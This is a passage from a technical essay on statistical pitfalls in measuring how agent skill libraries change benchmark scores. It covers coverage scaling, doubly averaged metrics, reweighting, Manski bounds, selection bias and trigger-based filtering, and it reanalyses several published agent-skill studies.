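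Normalised gains, which *SkillBuffBench* reports next to each absolute gain, have the opposite weighting problem. A normalised gain is usually defined as the improvement divided by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. It is 15/60, or 25%, on the eligible tasks and 3/40, or 7.5%, on the whole benchmark. Multiplying the 25% by coverage would give 5%. The correct multiplier is the eligible tasks' share of the baseline's *failures*, 60 of 200. The developer can scale the gain in points first, then divide by whatever the reader wants to compare it with, which avoids needing a separate multiplier for each kind of percentage.

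### Metrics averaged twice

Search engines often average a metric over each user's visits and then over users, so that a few heavy users can't dominate the result. If a feature appears only in some visits, the effect must be diluted at both levels. When Deng and Hu asked people to guess the formula, the popular answer was to multiply the average effect in visits with the feature by the share of users who encountered it, and then by the average share of those users' visits in which it appeared. Deng and Hu say in their slides that this answer is wrong and potentially "way off".

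Their counterexample has two users and a feature that shortens the time a person needs to find a satisfactory result:

| | Visits | Visits with the feature | Change in those visits | Average change over all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User 1** | 2 | 1 | −100 ms | −50 ms |
| **User 2** | 10 | 1 | −20 ms | −2 ms |

The true effect is the average of −50 and −2, or −26 ms. The popular formula starts with the average change in visits with the feature, which is −60 ms. Both users encountered the feature, so the share of users is 1. The feature appeared in half of one user's visits and a tenth of the other's, an average of 0.3. The formula gives −60 × 1 × 0.3 = −18 ms, which understates the true effect by nearly a third.

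The correct order is to dilute each user's effect by that user's own share of visits and average afterwards. Write $r_i$ for the share of user $i$'s visits in which the feature appeared and $d_i$ for the average effect in those visits. Deng and Hu's exact formula is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{Tr}}r_i\,d_i,$$

where the sum runs over users who met the feature and $N$ counts all users. For the two users it gives (0.5 × −100 + 0.1 × −20)/2 = −26. The popular formula replaces the average of the products $r_id_i$ with the product of the averages, which is right in expectation if $r_i$ and $d_i$ are independent. In the example they aren't, because the user who saw the feature in a larger share of visits also gained more from it. The missing 8 ms is exactly the covariance between the two.

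Deng and Hu consider such dependence very common, because heavy and light users may respond differently to a feature and also encounter it at different rates. In some of Microsoft's experiments, the popular formula gave an estimate outside the 95% confidence interval computed directly by comparing all users. The exact formula holds only if the feature has no effect in visits without it and does not change the number of visits.

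The same structure appears in agent benchmarks when a task has several subtasks and its score is the share the agent completes. Suppose a treatment can affect only some of the subtasks. For task $i$, let $r_i$ be the share of its subtasks that the treatment can affect and $d_i$ its average effect on those. The effect on the task's score is $r_id_i$, and the full-benchmark effect is

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\in E}w_i\,r_i\,d_i.$$

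In the running example, suppose 50 of the 100 eligible tasks have two subtasks and 50 have ten, and the treatment can affect one subtask in each task. It raises the success rate on the affected subtask by 40 points in the short tasks and by 10 points in the long ones. Task scores then rise by 20 points and 1 point, an average of 10.5, so the full-benchmark effect is 0.2 × 10.5 = +2.1 points. The popular formula multiplies the average gain of 25 points by the average share of 0.3 and by coverage, which gives +1.5. If the larger gain were in the long tasks instead, the true effect would be +0.9, but the popular formula would still give +1.5. Replacing the average share with the pooled share, 100 of 600 subtasks, changes the formula's result to +0.8, because pooling gives each long task five times the weight of a short one.

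Subtasks may have unequal weights too. In *AlphaEval*, a task's score can be a weighted average of several evaluations, with weights that domain experts chose. Then $r_i$ is the weight of the affected evaluations within the task, and $d_i$ has to use the same weights.

Neither formula works if a task passes only when every subtask does, as in SWE-bench Verified, where one failing test fails the whole solution. Suppose a task has two independent subtasks and a treatment raises the success rate on one of them from 50% to 90%. The task's pass rate rises from 25% to 45% if the agent completes the other subtask half the time, but stays at zero if the agent never completes it. The average effect on subtasks is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to calculate the change in the task's pass rate.

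The formulas also fail when the treatment changes how many items are averaged. For example, an evaluator might score an agent by the share of its tool calls that succeed. A retry rule adds calls, so it changes the denominator as well as the numerator, and the share can fall even though the agent finishes more tasks. Deng and Hu advise against using a ratio when its denominator changes, and Microsoft suggests tracking the denominator as a separate metric.

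Agent developers can usually avoid this problem by running each eligible task to the end, grading all of it, and taking the difference in task scores, which already contains $r_id_i$. They need to combine $r_i$ and $d_i$ themselves only if they grade the affected subtasks alone.

### How far other weights would change the result

The full-benchmark effect uses the benchmark's own weights by definition. Those weights often reflect how many usable tasks the designers found in each place, which may not match the mix of tasks in anyone's actual work, so a gain might not hold under a different mix.

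SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 repositories of very uneven size, and its score is the share of tasks solved. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recomputed the scores of 134 public submissions with equal weight for each repository. The largest change was 12.0 points. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. The change in their order means little because their 95% intervals under the new weights overlap heavily, at 69.0% to 83.3% for Live-SWE-agent and 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE.

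To judge such swaps, Huang sorted each pair of submissions by what the data could support. A pair is *underpowered* if the interval for the reweighted gap includes zero or the gap is below 2 points. It is *target-sensitive* if the data are precise enough and the new weights either change the winner or clearly move the gap by more than 2 points. It is *stable* if the lead holds. Of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring submissions, 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. With an interval wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, none of the leads held.

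The weights may matter even though only one pair was target-sensitive. The estimated gap moved by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs and by at least 5 points in 7, but the data were mostly too imprecise to tell whether those movements were real. Relying on the estimates alone would overstate the effect of the weights. In a simulation where one agent truly led everywhere, a rule that ignored uncertainty declared 47 of 300 comparisons sensitive to the weights. Huang's counts probably exaggerate the problem for a developer testing one change, because two arms of the same agent have more similar results than two unrelated submissions and so should give more precise comparisons.

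The effect of reweighting also varies by benchmark. Weighting datasets equally moved scores on DataAgentBench by up to 9.2 points. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, weighting service domains equally moved the scores of the four systems Huang compared by at most 2.2 points.

Equal weighting is only one alternative. Huang's *sign-flip radius* is the smallest total change in the group weights, adding up absolute changes, that brings a lead to zero. Weight moved from one group to another counts twice, once for each group, so a radius of 0.25 corresponds to moving 12.5 percentage points of weight. Suppose a treatment gains 10 points in repositories with half of the weight and loses 6 points in the other half, for a total of +2. Each percentage point of weight moved from the first half to the second lowers the total by 0.16, so the effect reaches zero after 12.5 percentage points.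 A user whose work is split 35 to 65 should expect a loss. If the treatment helped in every repository, no reweighting could reverse the result, and Huang sets the radius to infinity.

The radius is calculated as if the measured deltas were exact, and weight can shift only among groups where both arms have runs. Huang calls a comparison *unsupported* if the chosen weights fall partly on a group that one agent never attempted. By that rule, the developer's comparison on 100 tasks does not by itself support any claim about the full benchmark. The results for the other 400 have to come from the zero-effect assumption.

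A developer who searches a small set of results for the weights under which a treatment does worst, or best, will also find that some mix looks extreme by chance. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SASST, that separates the search from the test by splitting the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half. On the discovery half, SASST picks the best-performing workflow and searches for a rule that shifts weight towards tasks where that workflow's advantage shrinks. The rule may use only facts known before a run, such as the goal's length, the required tools or the permissions. SASST then freezes the rule and repeats the comparison on the confirmation half.

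Xu and colleagues tried SASST on 80 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with three workflows and two runs each. With the small model Qwen3-8B, a workflow that added planning and a verification step beat the plain agent by 3.75 points on the 40 discovery tasks, a net difference of three runs out of 80. On the 40 confirmation tasks, the difference was 0.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, SASST picked a different workflow and different reweighting rules. It confirmed none of the ten planned claims for either model. When Xu and colleagues resampled the discovery tasks and searched again, the stability of the rules reached at most 0.37, below the 0.60 they required.

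The vanished gain is a fair warning about searching, but it isn't evidence that the workflows were equally good. Shifting weight onto some tasks leaves fewer that effectively count. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 40 for 40 equally weighted tasks and 20 if half of them carry all the weight. The stressed comparisons in the study had an effective size near 20. In simulations with 40 tasks and that effective size, the method detected a true ten-point loss only 3.9% of the time. With 200 tasks and an effective size of 100, it did so 40% of the time. A developer with 100 eligible tasks would have 50 left for confirmation after the split, too few to establish much about any mix other than the benchmark's own.

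## What can be said about tasks that were not run

The developer's figure of +3 points depends on the assumption that the library has no effect on the other 400 tasks. That assumption is only a guess for any task that the library could affect but that nobody ran with it installed.

Suppose the library could act on 300 tasks instead of 100, but the developer ran only 100 of them. Coverage is 60%, but the *measured share*, the share of the benchmark's tasks on which both arms ran, is still 20%. Multiplying the 15-point gain by coverage gives +9 points, which is correct if the other 200 eligible tasks would gain as much on average as the 100 measured ones. Multiplying it by the measured share gives +3 points, which is correct if those 200 tasks would gain nothing. The two multipliers are easy to confuse because both are 20% in the original example, where the developer ran every eligible task.

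### Four assumptions

The hardest case is a library whose descriptions appear in every prompt and might change any answer. All 500 tasks are then eligible, and 400 of them have baseline runs but no treated runs. The identity behind the scaling formula also holds for a split into measured and unmeasured tasks. With equal task weights and a measured share $m$, it becomes

$$\Delta=m\,\Delta_M+(1-m)\,\Delta_U,$$

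where $\Delta_M$ and $\Delta_U$ are the average effects on the two groups. Here $m$ is 0.2 and the estimate of $\Delta_M$ is +15. The answer depends on what the developer is willing to assume about $\Delta_U$:

| Assumption about the 400 tasks | Average effect there | Full-benchmark effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | 0 | +3.0 |
| Same effect as on the measured tasks | +15 | +15.0 |
| Effect predicted from task type (worked out below) | +8.75 | +10.0 |
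| None | −65 to +35 | −49 to +31 |

The same-effect assumption would hold on average if the developer had drawn the 100 tasks at random. Developers more often run the tasks where they expect a change to help, and then the measured gain will usually be larger than the gain on the rest. Prediction from task type needs only the weaker assumption that measured and unmeasured tasks *of the same type* gain equally. The last row assumes only that the agent solves between 0 and 400 of the 400 tasks.

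Assuming zero and assuming +15 both fix the unknown effect at a single value, and the data on the 100 tasks support neither. Zero looks more cautious because it is the smaller number. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes a principle from Charles Manski, the economist who developed the no-assumption approach: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

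### Bounds and break-even values

Manski's method fills in the missing outcomes twice, once with the worst possible values and once with the best. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the simplest version, which he proposed in 1989 for a population with some missing outcomes. For a share, such as the share of people with a job, the resulting interval is as wide as the fraction of people whose outcome is missing. Manski applied the idea to treatment effects in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990).

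The baseline solved 260 of the 400 unmeasured tasks. At worst, the treated agent would fail all 260 and gain none, and at best it would keep them and solve the remaining 140. Adding the net gain of 15 on the measured tasks gives a change of between −245 and +155 tasks out of 500:

$$\frac{15-260}{500}=-49\text{ points},\qquad \frac{15+140}{500}=+31\text{ points}.$$

The interval is 80 points wide because 80% of the tasks have no treated run. If the baseline had not run on those 400 tasks either, the effect there could be anything from −100 to +100 points, and the interval for the whole benchmark would be −77 to +83. Knowing the baseline results therefore halves the width. These calculations treat the observed scores as exact, but scores vary from run to run, so the true uncertainty is larger.

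An interval from −49 to +31 is too wide to use in deciding whether to ship a skill library. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds often include zero, and that Cochran used the same idea for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often so conservative. Running more tasks narrows the bounds slowly. If the gain stayed at 15 points and the baseline kept solving 65% of the tasks still to be run, the developer would have to run both arms on 407 of the 500 tasks before the bounds excluded zero, and by then it would be simpler to run the remaining 93 too.

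The bounds are more useful as a starting point for adding assumptions one at a time. Suppose the developer can defend the claim that the average effect on the unmeasured tasks is within $b$ points of zero. The full-benchmark effect then lies within

$$m\,\Delta_M\pm(1-m)\,b.$$

With $b=2$ this is 3 ± 1.6, or +1.4 to +4.6 points, but the choice of 2 needs evidence. The random sample of 50 excluded tasks discussed earlier had an interval of about ±10 points. If that interval were centred on zero, it would support no bound smaller than $b=10$, and the full-benchmark effect could be anything from −5 to +11 points.

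A developer who can't defend any particular $b$ can instead report the break-even value, which is the average effect on the unmeasured tasks that would bring the total to zero:

$$\Delta_U^{*}=-\frac{m\,\Delta_M}{1-m}=-\frac{3}{0.8}=-3.75\text{ points}.$$

Readers can then judge whether a loss of 3.75 points is plausible. It isn't for a tool that can't start without a PDF, but it might be for a library that adds fifty skill descriptions to every prompt.

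Assumptions about direction also narrow the bounds. If the library does no net harm on the unmeasured tasks, the lower bound rises from −49 to +3. If the developer ran the most promising tasks first, so that the rest gain no more on average than the measured ones, the upper bound falls from +31 to +15. Under both assumptions, the range runs from +3, the zero-effect answer, to +15, the same-effect answer, so a developer who reports only one of these is reporting an extreme. Both assumptions can fail, and the evidence below includes a failure of each.

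### Reweighting by task type

Suppose the benchmark has 100 spreadsheet tasks and 400 coding tasks, and the developer ran 60 spreadsheet tasks and 40 coding tasks. The library gained a net 12 spreadsheet tasks (+20 points) and a net 3 coding tasks (+7.5 points), for the same total of 15 tasks out of 100 as before. But spreadsheet tasks make up 60% of the measured tasks and only 20% of the benchmark, so the plain average of +15 points gives them too much weight.

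*Post-stratification* corrects this by estimating the effect separately for each type and averaging the results with the benchmark's weights:

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_g W_g\,\hat\Delta_g,$$

where $W_g$ is the total weight of type $g$ in the benchmark and $\hat\Delta_g$ is the average effect on the measured tasks of that type. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7.5 = +10 points. The type must depend only on facts fixed before any run, like eligibility. When the premise holds, the correction works fairly well. In a simulation by Huang, who used the same formula to reweight leaderboard scores, it reduced the average error by about 30%.

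The formula depends on measured and unmeasured tasks of the same type having the same average effect. That would not hold if the developer had picked the 60 spreadsheet tasks because the skills looked most useful there. If the other 40 gained nothing, the true effect would be +8.4, but the formula would still give +10. The formula also gives 80% of the weight to a coding estimate based on a net gain of three tasks.

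Splitting the types more finely can make the premise more believable, but it tends to leave some types with no measured tasks. Suppose 200 of the 400 coding tasks are server-configuration jobs, and the developer ran none of them. The formula requires an average effect for server configuration, which the developer doesn't have. Huang calls the types on which every compared agent has runs the *common support*. Here it covers 300 tasks, on which the estimated gain is 35 tasks, or +11.7 points.

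The developer can report +11.7 for those 300 tasks and make no claim about the benchmark. Calling this a full-benchmark effect would assume that the 200 server tasks also gain 11.7 points. If the developer assumes nothing about the server tasks, and the baseline solves 120 of them, the bounds for the whole benchmark are −17 to +23 points. This interval is half as wide as the original because the type-by-type premise supplies 200 of the 400 missing effects.

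### Adjusting for difficulty

Forecasting tournaments have a similar problem when people choose which questions to answer. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same 20 questions, and Ana averages 0.15 while Ben averages 0.20. Ana also answers 80 harder questions and averages 0.30 on them. Her overall average is 0.27 and Ben's is 0.20, so Ben looks better even though Ana beat him on the questions they shared.

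One remedy is to model each score as the sum of the forecaster's level and the question's difficulty, with each question's difficulty the same for all forecasters. This puts Ana 0.05 ahead, which matches her lead on the shared questions. The model also predicts that Ben would have averaged 0.35 on the 80 questions he skipped, because it assumes that Ana's lead is the same on every question. But Ben may have skipped those questions because he knew nothing about them, in which case her lead there would be larger.

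Applied to two arms of an agent instead of Ana and Ben, the model would use the baseline's runs on the 400 unmeasured tasks to estimate their difficulty, then add the measured 15 points to the baseline's score there. The full-benchmark effect would be +15 points, as under the same-effect assumption. Adjusting for difficulty corrects for tasks that are harder for both arms, but it can't show whether a treatment helps less on the tasks where nobody tried it.

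### What happens when people choose where to test

Economists have tested the same-effect assumption with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The company Opower sent them out for electric utilities across the United States, nearly always as randomised trials. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 of these trials, with 8.6 million households. It uses detailed data from the first ten to predict the average effect in the next 101, then compares the predictions with the actual results.

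The first ten trials reduced electricity use by about 1.7%, and the later ones by an average of 1.26%. Allcott adjusted for differences between the households, first with a linear model and then by reweighting the early households to match the later averages. The linear model's prediction was still too high by 0.66 percentage points, roughly half of the true effect, and the reweighted prediction by 0.41 points, roughly a third. The linear adjustment moved the prediction in the wrong direction because homes with electric heating saved more and were more common in the later trials, so the model predicted larger savings there. For individual trials, the predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated.

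Part of the reason is that utilities often sent the first letters to heavy electricity users, who had the most to save, and expanded to other households later. But some of the selection happened without deliberate targeting of gains, because utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early and their customers responded more. Something similar could easily happen with agents if a developer starts with the repositories the team knows best and the team wrote the skills with those repositories in mind. Recording the programming language of each task would not remove that bias.

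Allcott calls the missing premise *external unconfoundedness*, which means that among units with the same recorded features, being in the sample is unrelated to the size of the effect. Running more trials doesn't ensure this, because ten trials chosen in a biased way can all be internally correct and still mislead about the eleventh. Choosing the trial sites at random would ensure it, and random sampling is much easier for an agent developer than for a company that needs a utility's consent.

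Selection can also make a gain look too small. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, had experienced open-source developers submit tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In METR's first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both intervals included zero.

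Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Random assignment kept the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but it couldn't correct for leaving out the tasks with the largest expected savings. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased the selection bias. A separate problem was that some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI.

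TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to predict AI's effect on the missing work from features of the submitted tasks. Developers had estimated beforehand how long each task would take with and without AI. Where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the measured speedup was 12%, compared with 5% elsewhere and 6% overall. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed, which gave an overall speedup of about 20%. This result depends on those assumptions and is weak evidence about the true figure. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and stresses that no such calculation can truly correct for missing data. Worst-case bounds work for a benchmark, whose scores must lie between 0 and 1, but they wouldn't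 help here because there is no limit to how long a task might take.

METR's experience undermines the skill library developer's upper limit of +15, which assumed that the omitted tasks would gain no more than the measured ones. A developer who leaves out long tasks because they are expensive could be leaving out the ones where the skills help most.

### Gains from skills matched to their tasks

Instead of extrapolating from their own 100 tasks, developers might use an average gain from a published benchmark, but that gain depends on how well the benchmark's skills match its tasks. In *SkillsBench*, access to skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% over 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Every task came with skills that someone had selected for it from public repositories or the contributors' earlier work. The rules barred these skills from containing answers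 to particular tasks, but the skills still matched their tasks far better than an arbitrary library would match an arbitrary task. If only a fifth of a benchmark's tasks had such a match and the rest were unaffected, the same 16.6-point gain on the matched tasks would raise the overall average by 3.3 points.

The selection of tasks also favoured large effects. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and a task could be rejected if runs with and without skills showed no measurable difference. An ordinary benchmark contains such tasks, so its average gain should be lower. Even among the 87 tasks that remained, the average gain ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics and operations research to 28.8 in natural science.

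If a task has no suitable skill, asking the agent to write one may lower its score. In *SkillsBench*'s tests of three combinations of model and harness, agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills, while the supplied skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Searching a marketplace is another option, but the skill that looks most relevant is not always the most useful. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower-ranked candidate beat the top-ranked one in 23% of the cases compared.

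A close match between skill and task doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 public software-engineering skills and had a language model write ten tasks to exercise what each one teaches. They ran all 980 tasks with and without the skill under four combinations of model and harness, loading the full skill at the start so that the agent couldn't overlook it. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, whereas the average gain on the 16 software-engineering tasks in *SkillsBench* was 11.6 points.

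The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single difference. *SkillsBench* counts whole tasks passed, while *SWE-Skills-Bench* gives partial credit and has a high baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. But limited room can't explain the whole gap, because 35 of the skills without a detectable effect had a baseline below 80%, and for 20 of those the score changed by less than 2 points. The filter that removed tasks without a difference probably accounts for some of the gap. Whether an unmeasured task has a matching skill is a poor predictor of its gain, since tasks with one gained over 11 points in one benchmark and almost nothing in the other.

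Han and colleagues classified four of the 98 skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, testing them at the 5% level would still produce about five false alarms, so six significant results are close to what chance alone would give. But two of the six are hard to attribute to chance. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised scores by 17.7 points, and one for asynchronous programming in Python lowered them by 17.0. Both effects had the same sign under all four combinations.

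These losses bear on the assumption that a library does no net harm on tasks nobody has measured. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder named `ci/`, but the skill's template for such files used a different location. With the skill loaded, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template's location and failed 14 of the 16 checks, all of which it passed without the skill. The template did harm because it fitted the task so closely, so the unmeasured tasks most at risk may be those most like the ones a skill was written for. Across its ten tasks and all four combinations, this skill lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points. That loss was not statistically significant, but an average loss of that size on the developer's 400 unmeasured tasks would more than cancel the library's gain.

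## Selecting tasks by what the agent did during the run

Counting only the tasks on which the agent opened a skill can overstate the gain, even though a skill that the agent never opened seems unable to have changed anything. In the running example, the library could act on 100 tasks, and the agent opened a skill on 70 of them. Suppose the net gain of 15 tasks consists of a net gain of 18 on those 70 and a net loss of 3 on the other 30. Keeping only the 70 gives a paired delta of 18/70, or +25.7 points. Multiplying that by their 14% share of the benchmark gives +3.6 points instead of +3.0, because the developer has discarded a net loss of 3 tasks based on what the treated agent did.

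*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this kind of filter. In one task in Jarmak's benchmark, the agent ran for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because both arms had effectively received the same treatment. The filter may also reduce noise. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compared runs with and without skills on the same tasks and found the benefits concentrated in a small set of cases, so most tasks provide little information about the skills.

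Jarmak adds the safeguard of declaring the rule before looking at any outcomes, which stops an evaluator from choosing whichever filter makes the tool look best. But a rule fixed in advance can still bias the result, because the tool use and the outcome come from the same run. An agent may open a debugging skill because the run is going badly, or a formatting skill because it has nearly finished. Selecting on the *trigger*, the event in which the agent uses the treatment, then also selects unlucky or lucky runs.

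### Why pairing does not remove the bias

Pairing removes differences in difficulty between tasks. It leaves the luck of the two runs, which averages out over all tasks but need not average out over tasks selected by the trigger. Let $R=1$ if the treated run triggered. Zhang splits the paired delta on those tasks into three parts, written here in the notation used so far:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1-s_0\mid R=1]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mu_1-\mu_0\mid R=1]}_{\text{trigger-weighted task effect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_1-\mu_1\mid R=1]}_{\text{treated-run selection}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_0-\mu_0\mid R=1]}_{\text{control-run selection}}$$

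The trigger-weighted task effect averages the treatment's real effect across tasks, with more weight on tasks that trigger more often. A task that triggers in 90% of runs counts nine times as much as one that triggers in 10%. Treated-run selection measures how much better the triggered runs did than the treated agent usually does on the same tasks. Control-run selection measures the same difference for the baseline runs paired with them. If the arms run independently, control-run selection is zero, because whether a baseline run does better or worse than usual on a task doesn't depend on what the treated agent did.

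Zhang illustrates the problem with a module that does nothing. Every task is identical, and each arm solves it with probability one half, as if by tossing a coin. The treated agent triggers the module exactly when its coin comes up as a success. On 500 tasks, with independent runs, the expected results are:

| | Tasks | Treated passes | Baseline passes | Paired delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Triggered** | 250 | 250 | 125 | +50 points |
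| **Not triggered** | 250 | 0 | 125 | −50 points |
| **All** | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

A developer who keeps only the triggered tasks measures a 50-point gain from a useless module. Multiplying that gain by the 50% trigger rate gives an estimate of +25 points for the whole benchmark. Including the other half of the tasks, where the measured change is −50 points, gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−50) = 0, the true effect. Running 5,000 tasks instead of 500 would narrow the interval around the +25 estimate without correcting it.

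The bias can also be downward, making a helpful skill look harmful. Suppose half of all runs make an early mistake, after which the agent solves the task 20% of the time, compared with 80% otherwise. A debugging skill raises the 20% to 40%, and the agent opens it only after a mistake. The overall success rate rises from 50% to 60%, so the true effect is +10 points. On the triggered tasks, the treated agent passes 40% of the time, but the independent baseline runs pass 50% of the time because half of them made no mistake. The paired delta is therefore −10 points, and the scaled estimate is −5 points.

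### What a shared seed repairs

One way to couple the two arms is to give both the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how this affects the variance of the difference between two models' scores:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(s_1-s_0)=\text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(s_1-s_0)+2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(s_1,s_0).$$

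Using the same draws for both arms makes the comparison more precise if the arms tend to succeed under the same draws. In tests on exam questions, school mathematics and short programs, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples with shared draws to reach the same conclusions as with separate draws.

Perfect sharing would fix both examples above. If both arms used the same coin flip, the useless module would show a delta of zero on the triggered tasks. In the debugging example, both arms would make their early mistakes on the same tasks, so the delta would be 40% minus 20%, or +20 points. Multiplying by the 50% trigger rate would then give the correct +10. The scaling formula works here because the treated agent does exactly what the baseline does in every run that doesn't trigger.

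A seed rarely links two agent runs this closely. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) explains that a seeded request draws the same random numbers at each step, whatever the prompt. Because the numbers are tied to positions in the output rather than to decisions, if one agent writes an extra sentence early on, the draws that decided which file the other agent opened may decide the wording of a comment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of agent training, describes attaching each draw in the environment to a particular event, so that the draws still match when the two runs go through different sequences. It also gives a counterexample showing that, even then, shared draws do not always reduce variance.

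The seed also does not control variation that comes from batching requests on a server. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that rerunning four agents on such a server with the same seed changed 1.4 to 6.3% of the verdicts.

If the two arms share only some of their randomness, only part of the bias is removed. If the two coins in Zhang's example have a correlation of 0.6, the baseline passes 80% of the triggered tasks instead of 50%. The useless module then shows a gain of 20 points on those tasks, and the scaled estimate is +10. An evaluator who knew that correlation could correct for it. But with only one run of each arm per task under a shared seed, the evaluator can't tell how much of the agreement comes from luck and how much from tasks that are easy or hard for both arms.

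### Seventeen models with a skill search

The largest test of trigger-based selection comes from Cho and Park, who ran 17 language models with and without their skill search tool, using the same seed and settings for both. They examined a cruder measure, the *retrieval lift*, which uses only the runs with the tool and compares accuracy on tasks where the search returned a skill with accuracy on the rest. These are different tasks, and a model may search more often on the easier ones.

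Their alternative keeps the tasks where the search returned a skill and compares the two arms on those tasks. On three sets of 80 programming tasks, this paired contrast had the opposite sign from the lift for 5, 6 and 3 of the 13 models with enough data, respectively. The most striking reversal was on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where Llama-3.3-70B had a lift of +14.2 points and a paired contrast of −39.4.

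Cho and Park are right that the lift is misleading. But the −39.4 doesn't show what the retrieved skills did either, and their appendix contains the numbers needed to see why. It gives the overall effect of access to the search tool and the gains and regressions on tasks with a returned skill. The published percentages all fit 240 paired tasks per model, or three sets of 80. On that assumption, the contrast on the remaining tasks follows by subtraction:

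| Model | Tasks with a skill | Contrast on those tasks | Contrast on the others | Scaled estimate | Measured overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 99 | −39.4 | −44.0 | −16.3 | −42.1 |
| **GLM4-32B** | 187 | −14.4 | −32.1 | −11.3 | −18.3 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite** | 109 | −11.0 | −24.4 | −5.0 | −18.3 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 124 | −9.7 | −9.5 | −5.0 | −9.6 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 154 | −11.0 | −3.5 | −7.1 | −8.3 |

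Llama-3.3-70B had 3 gains and 42 regressions on the 99 tasks where it received a skill, a net loss of 39. Its net loss over all 240 tasks was 101, so 62 of that came from the 141 tasks where it received no skill. Scaling the contrast on the 99 tasks would have missed more than half of the net loss. For all twelve models that received a skill on at least ten tasks, the scaled estimate is closer to zero than the measured effect.

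By the same numbers, about two-thirds of Llama-3.3-70B's 14.2-point lift was already present in the baseline. Without any search tool, the model was 9.6 points more accurate on the 99 tasks than on the other 141.

A loss on tasks where a model received no skill could come from the tool's presence in the prompt or from selection. If the runs that triggered a skill went better than average by chance, the remaining runs must have gone worse than average. The overall effect avoids this ambiguity because it includes every task. Selection also can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's 65.8-point loss, described earlier, because that model never received a skill.

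Cho and Park also changed what the search returned, using two models on programming tasks. The table gives the paired contrast where a skill came back and the overall effect, both in points:

| Search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2, contrast | DeepSeek-V3.2, overall | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, contrast | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal skills** | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
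| **Nothing** | undefined | −10.0 | undefined | −15.4 |
| **Uninformative filler** | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| **Irrelevant skills** | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| **Corrupted skills** | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

When the search returned nothing, DeepSeek-V3.2 still lost 10.0 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite lost 15.4. Cho and Park count a trigger only when a skill comes back, so this condition has a trigger rate of zero, and the scaling formula would give an effect of zero. Irrelevant skills lowered scores about as much as relevant ones. Smaller differences between conditions are less reliable, because the normal condition used three different sets of tasks while the others repeated a single set. On the tasks they shared, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite scored lower with normal skills than with filler in all three comparisons, but only one interval excluded zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored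 no lower with normal skills than with filler.

DeepSeek-V3.2 received a skill on 97% of the programming tasks in the normal condition, so the contrast on those tasks is almost the same as its overall effect. Selection matters much more for a skill that the agent opens in a third of runs.

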